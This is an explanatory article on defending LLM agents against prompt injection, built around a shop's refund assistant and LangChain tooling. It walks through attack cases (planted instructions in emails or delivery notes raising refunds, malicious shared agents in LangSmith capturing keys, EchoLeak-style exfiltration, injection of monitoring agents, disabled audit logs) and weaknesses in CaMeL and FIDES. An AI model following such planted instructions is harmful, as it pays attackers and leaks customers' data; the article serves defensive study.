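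Refused calls matter because they often come before a successful attack. In the test of ScopeGate, a log of only completed calls would have contained none of the attacking model's unauthorized attempts. OWASP recommends recording each decision to permit or refuse a call, with a short reason, and raising an alert when one agent or session has unusually many refusals.

An alert can also respond to a sequence of calls that would each be acceptable alone. OWASP gives the example of a sensitive operation that follows the retrieval of outside content. If the shop applied this literally, every refund would set off an alert, since the assistant always reads the customer's email first, and staff would soon ignore the alerts. A more useful alert would go off when the assistant refunds an order it never looked up. To set this up, the developer has to describe what a normal run looks like, which is much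 easier for a support assistant than for a general-purpose agent.

OWASP also advises keeping logs where the agent cannot alter them, in a form that shows any tampering. One attacker on VulnCheck's Langflow servers turned off the audit log, so missing entries should also raise an alert. The model's written reasoning can be worth recording, but OWASP warns that it is also model output and may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision. Investigators should rely on the inputs, outputs and actions.

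A company might use another agent to watch the logs because people cannot keep up with the volume. OWASP suggests this as an addition to human oversight and warns that attackers can target the monitoring agent too. The logs contain text that outsiders wrote, so the monitoring agent is also exposed to prompt injection.

### When the monitoring platform exposes the data

LangSmith is LangChain's platform for testing and monitoring LLM applications. It includes LangChain Hub, where people share prompts and ready-made agents. In 2024, researchers at Noma Security found a flaw in LangSmith with a severity score of 8.8 and named it AgentSmith.

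A shared agent could specify which server received its requests to the model. Noma's Sasi Levi and Gal Moyal, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), explain that an attacker could publish an agent that used their own server. Anyone who tried the agent would unknowingly send that server their prompts, uploaded files and API keys. If a company copied the agent into its own account, the leak could continue with every later use.

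The agent could appear to work normally, because the attacker's server could forward each request to a real model and return the answer. A trace containing only the prompt and the reply would not have revealed this. The trace would also have needed to record which server handled the request and who had chosen that server.

Noma reported the flaw on October 29, 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on November 6. LangSmith now also warns users who copy an agent with a custom server setting. The public learned of the flaw in June 2025.

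A related flaw, CVE-2026-45134, affected the code applications use to download prompts from LangSmith. As Debian's *CVE-2026-45134* explains, this code did not distinguish a stranger's public prompt from one belonging to the user's own organization. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* warns that a malicious prompt could redirect an application's model requests or let an attacker intercept them. Version 0.8.0 of the Python package and 0.6.0 of the JavaScript package fixed the flaw. An organization's own prompts can also be dangerous, because someone who steals a team member's access could replace one, and the application would load it without any additional warning.

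The stored traces also contain data worth stealing. Miggo Security found a flaw, CVE-2026-25750, that let an attacker take over a LangSmith account if a logged-in user visited a malicious web page. LangSmith accepted a server address from a link without checking it, and the user's browser then sent that server a token giving access to the account. The attacker had five minutes to use the token and could, in that time, read traces containing database queries, customer records and the developer's instructions to the model.

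Miggo reported the flaw on December 1, 2025, and LangChain fixed it that month by accepting only server addresses the user had approved in advance. LangChain found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Customers who run LangSmith on their own servers need version 0.12.71 or later.

More detailed traces make attacks easier to investigate but expose more data if stolen. Miggo advises companies to remove sensitive data before it reaches the monitoring platform. OWASP's advice to store identifiers and hashes of retrieved passages instead of the full text serves the same purpose. An investigator can then reconstruct what the model read only if the company has kept the original documents, including versions since changed or deleted.

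## Designs that limit the damage when a model is fooled

Good records help a company notice an attack, but the company may already have paid out money by then. Some designs instead restrict what a model can do after it follows an attacker's instructions, so they work even if no component recognizes the attack. Microsoft's rule of thumb for this approach is that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do because of a planted instruction or the model's own mistake.

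### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and carries values between the models. It stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name.

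In this design the privileged model takes its task from a trusted user. The refund assistant's user is a customer whom the shop has no reason to trust, so the shop itself would have to supply the task. For the broken lamp, the steps would be:

1. The application matches the sender to a customer account and gives the privileged model a standing task: handle a refund request from this customer. The model does not see the email.
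2. The privileged model asks for the order number and the type of complaint. The quarantined model reads the email and answers.
3. The controller stores the order number as `$order`. It passes on the complaint type only if it belongs to a fixed set, such as "damaged", "late" or "other".
4. The privileged model sees "damaged" and requests the lookup tool with `$order`. The controller fills in the real number and stores the result, including the delivery note, as `$record`.
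5. The privileged model requests the refund tool with `$order` and the price field of `$record`. The controller fills in both values, and the payment goes out.

An instruction in the delivery note can't raise the refund to 900 euros, because code copies the price and neither model reads the note. An instruction in the email reaches only a model that has no tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such agents, states that with a fixed plan, an injection cannot add a tool call but can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. Here, the model could return somebody else's order number, and the controller would refund that order.

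The guarantee also depends on the controller never passing free text from the quarantined model to the privileged one. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake in the controller can undo the protection. LangChain supplies only part of what a controller needs. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which compares agent frameworks, LangChain 1.3.11 and LangGraph 1.2.8 can pass a stored object to a tool without showing it to the model, but the model cannot refer to that object by name, so a developer would have to add that ability.

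### CaMeL: a fixed plan and values with a known origin

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses wrong values by tracking where each value came from. In the paper's main example, as Willison (2025) describes it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. With only the two-model design, an instruction hidden in the notes can replace the address, so that the document goes to the attacker.

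*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains how the system works. The privileged model reads the trusted request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calling the tools and the quarantined model as needed. It tags every value with its source and permitted readers, and a value computed from others inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that can allow or refuse the call. This is per-call authorization that can also use each argument's origin.

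For the refund assistant, the shop's policies might treat the values like this:

| Value | Origin | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account | The application's match of the sender | Accept |
| Order number | The quarantined model, from the email | Accept only if the order belongs to this customer |
| Amount | The price field of the order table | Accept |
| Text of the reply | The quarantined model, from the email and the order record | Send only to this customer |

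If an email tricked the quarantined model into returning another customer's order number, the attack would now fail. The policy could block the refund or require an employee's approval.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot change the plan or send a value somewhere the policies forbid. This assumes that the request, the tools and the interpreter are trustworthy and that somebody writes correct policies and keeps them up to date. Willison, who called CaMeL the first credible defence of its kind, worries most about that last assumption. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's results in advance because, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out, the model must write code to process those results before it has seen any.

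The interpreter's tracking has gaps too. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that when a plan changes a variable only if a secret condition is true, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. Otherwise, the unchanged variable can still reveal the secret. They also found that CaMeL retries failed plans in an outer loop that it doesn't track, which can leak a secret bit by bit. Both gaps concern secrecy, so they would matter more for an assistant that searches company files than for the rule on order numbers.

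### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, in which the agent chooses each step after reading the last result instead of following a plan fixed in advance. Every piece of data has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Data made from several pieces is untrusted if any piece is, and only people allowed to read all the pieces may read the result.

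When the refund assistant looks up the lamp, FIDES shows the planning model the price, which is trusted, and replaces the delivery note with a variable name. If the planning model reads the note, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and a policy blocks the refund tool from then on. The planning model can instead ask an isolated model a yes-or-no question about the note, such as whether the customer reports damage. A policy may accept that answer because one bit is too little to contain an instruction.

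In the refund case, however, whether the shop pays depends on that one bit. A customer who falsely reports a broken lamp can still get 90 euros back, but can't get 900 euros or a refund for someone else's order.

FIDES guarantees that data does not flow directly to places where its labels don't allow it, but someone can still infer a secret from the agent's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues accepted this because a stronger guarantee would block too many tool calls. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. In their tests, they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A shop has no such list of attacks, and if a developer labels the delivery note as trusted because it comes from the shop's own database, FIDES will show it to the planning model.

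Developers can already use FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES as middleware for Microsoft Agent Framework, a competitor of LangChain. LangChain's own middleware could hold similar checks. But the Cisco product that LangChain presents as a way to secure agents through middleware still has to recognize the attack, because it allows or blocks calls according to what it detects, such as a suspected injection.

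### Simpler patterns and the Rule of Two

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Two of the six are Willison's two-model design and the approach used in CaMeL, and the other four are simpler.

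| Pattern | In the refund assistant | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The model picks "refund latest order", and code fills in the order and price | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan then execute: the model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | The assistant will look up one order, refund it and reply | Change the values in those calls |
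| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | One model per email returns only a complaint type | Get the wrong answer for that email |
| Context minimization: the application removes the user's message after its first use | The model that writes the reply sees the order record but not the email | Influence the first step |

For a furniture shop's support chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimization. They also recommend that the application keep the model from accessing any other customer's data during a session. They ran no experiments, so they describe drawbacks without measuring them. For this chatbot, the main drawback is that the action selector refuses valid requests the developers did not foresee.

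Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for deciding when an agent needs supervision. Meta lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of them unless a person or another reliable check approves its actions. The rule guarantees protection only against the worst consequences of prompt injection, and Meta reports no measurements of its drawbacks.

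The refund assistant has all three properties because its job requires it to read strangers' emails, use order records and send money. The shop could use one session to read the email and another to pay. But if the first session passes on a free-text summary, that summary can include a planted instruction. The division helps only if the first session passes on restricted values, as in the two-model design. Otherwise, Meta's rule requires approval of each refund.

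### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox and narrow credentials apply least privilege to each tool. The shop would need a payment key that can only issue refunds, in addition to the read-only database account for order lookups. The refund tool would run as a separate process so that code elsewhere in the application could not read this key. A sandbox would also block connections to any address the assistant doesn't need.

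The operating system, the database and the payment company enforce these limits, so the limits hold even when the framework is faulty. They depend on the sandbox having no way out and the permissions being narrow. They also allow harmful uses of a permission along with legitimate ones. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an injected instruction can make a sandboxed agent email out confidential data because the agent is allowed to send email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about credentials, which may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there.

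According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, a LangChain agent can run shell commands only if the developer adds middleware that allows it. The developer then chooses whether the commands run in a sandbox, in a Docker container, or directly on the host machine, which gives the least protection.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect no loss of usefulness from sandboxing the Python code that a database agent writes, but limits on what an agent may do can reduce usefulness. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which enforces limits on delegated authority outside the model, reports a drop of 8.6 percentage points in task completion in its interactive setting with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its security test inserted the malicious tool call directly instead of trying to fool the model, which is appropriate because the control is supposed to work after the model has failed.

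### What the designs cost in completed tasks

Most measurements come from AgentDojo, which has tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The first three rows below are from Costa and colleagues, with the four settings weighted equally. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, ran CaMeL in all four settings. The banking results are from Garby and colleagues, who also tested Randori, an agent they built with formally verified tracking.

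| Design | Setting and model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | All four, GPT-4o | 84.3% | 152 |
| FIDES, policies off | All four, GPT-4o | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES, policies on | All four, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 0 |
| CaMeL | All four | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL, policies off | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
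| Randori, policies on | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

FIDES has strong security results but completes far fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, hiding untrusted data from the planning model lowered the task completion rate by 23.7 percentage points, and turning on the policies lowered it by another 10.6. (The paper's introduction gives a loss of only 6.3% without policies, which doesn't fit these figures and may refer to the newer o1 model.) FIDES still did better than the simplest alternative, an ordinary agent with the same labels and policies but no way to hide data, which completed 41.9% of tasks.

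CaMeL's results need more caution because developers of rival systems ran both tests. *SecureClaw*'s developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, and the 29.9% they reported for it is hard to reconcile with the CaMeL paper's claim that the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo. The banking setting has only 16 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for CaMeL's 37.5% runs from about 11% to 64%. But Garby and colleagues got the same 37.5% with a second model and cite a separate test on Slack tasks in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21.

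Garby and colleagues also sorted the banking attacks by what stopped them. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop the attack. Only the other 47 tested the policies. A high overall score on AgentDojo can therefore be weak evidence of how well a system tracks data.

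These designs also use more computation. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an unprotected agent used, while a FIDES-style design added 29.6 times as many. The FIDES-style agent sent the full history to the planning model at every step, while the CaMeL-style agent planned once.

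### The designs against the seven cases

In the next table, "prevented" means the design would have stopped the main harm in the case, and "contained" means it would have stopped some attacks or reduced the damage. The ratings are based on how the designs work, not on tests, and assume sensible policies. The last column shows the effect of installing the vendor's fixes.

| Case | Two models | CaMeL or FIDES | Action selector | Rule of Two | Sandbox and narrow credentials | Vendor's fixes |
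|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL or code written by the model | Contained | Contained | Prevented | Contained | Contained | Contained |
| LangChain serialization flaw | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Contained | Prevented |
| LangGraph checkpoint flaws | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Contained | Prevented |
| Langflow flaws | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Contained | Prevented |
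| EchoLeak | Not affected | Prevented, if policies cover answers | Prevented | Prevented | Contained | Prevented |
| Unauthorized refund | Contained | Prevented | Prevented | Contained | Contained | Not affected |
| Compromised reviewing agent | Not affected | Contained | Contained | Contained | Contained | Not affected |

Three rows concern faults in the framework's own code, which designs that separate plans from data do not prevent. Suppose the refund assistant used CaMeL with a version of langchain-core from before the serialization fix. The quarantined model reads a malicious email and returns a structured record, which the interpreter tags as untrusted. When the application saves the run and loads it again, the loader finds the reserved key in the record and creates an object. This happens before the assistant requests any tool, so no policy runs. The tag would have kept the record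 out of the refund tool, but the loader does not check it. CaMeL and FIDES assume that the software around the model works correctly, which is not true when it has a deserialization flaw.

Updating the framework, by contrast, can fix flaws in its code but doesn't stop an attacker from fooling the model. Even with every package up to date, an email can lead the assistant to propose a refund on someone else's order, and LangChain will then run the call as designed.

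The EchoLeak attack needed no tool call, only an answer that contained a web address. A quarantined model that reads an outside email together with internal files can write such an answer, so separating the models is not enough. Willison anticipated this in 2023 and proposed forbidding links and images that point to unapproved addresses wherever a model might mix private data with untrusted text. By default, FIDES checks policies only before tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. Developers can check replies too, as Costa and colleagues note, and a product like Copilot would need those checks. The action selector would also have stopped the leak, but it keeps the assistant from reading what it finds, which makes the assistant of little use for answering questions about company files.

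The two-model design, CaMeL and FIDES all trust the user's request, so when a model writes SQL, they help against text planted in the database but not against a malicious user. If the reviewer were compromised, the policies of CaMeL or FIDES would still apply when the paying agent called a tool, much like the policy check in the four-agent experiment.

### The loss of flexibility

The main objection to these designs is that they restrict the ability people use agents for, which is changing a plan after reading something unexpected. The completion rates above seem to support this objection.

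Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that those rates rest on an unfair comparison. An unprotected agent completes more tasks only if it may take every action unsupervised, but many real agents ask a person before doing anything consequential. The researchers therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents using the o3-mini model completed without needing approval.

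| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Approvals needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels, asks only when a policy would block a call | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES, asks only when a policy would block a call | 50.1% | 18.8 |

A version of FIDES that tells the model about the policies, so that it can plan around them, completed 59.1% of tasks without approvals. By this measure, labels make an agent more independent, but only compared with one that must ask about every action. Labels also replace approval only as a defence against attackers, because they do not catch a model that misunderstands its task.

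An agent loses flexibility under these designs mainly when outside text has to determine its next step. Costa and colleagues found that in 95% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 90% of its travel tasks, the agent could choose its steps without reading such text, though it often needed an isolated model to summarize the text or extract information from it. The share was about 56% for banking and 57% for Slack. Even when the design permits a task, the model still has to manage the hidden variables correctly. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o but 68% with o1, so part of the measured loss should shrink as models improve.

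The loss is small for routine work such as the refund assistant's, which nearly always means looking up an order, deciding, paying and replying. Employees can handle the letters that don't fit. The loss is also small for many email tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it very unlikely that untrusted data should determine which actions an email assistant takes, or in what order.

The loss is large when the user wants the agent to act on instructions in somebody else's text. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, a planner that never sees the email can confirm that a payment is expected but not the amount or the recipient, a limitation *PlanGuard* (2026) acknowledges in its own design. In both of Randori's failures, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labeling the file as untrusted does not show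 whether the bill in it is genuine.

A person can settle such cases by endorsing a text, which means declaring it trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks for the agent, which the person can endorse once instead of approving ten actions. The person must then read the whole email carefully, since any planted instruction in it would become trusted too. Randori instead lets the model write endorsements into its plan before seeing any outside data. Without these endorsements, Randori's completion rate with the model Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%, but the attack on the payment file no longer worked.

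These designs also make agents much less useful for coding and open-ended research. The safest coding agent that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe receives outside code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, without the explanations and examples a programmer would want. A research agent has to follow leads it finds on web pages, so a fixed plan would defeat its purpose. For research, Meta suggests letting the agent browse freely and change its plan, but running the browser in a sandbox without saved logins and limiting the agent's access to private information.
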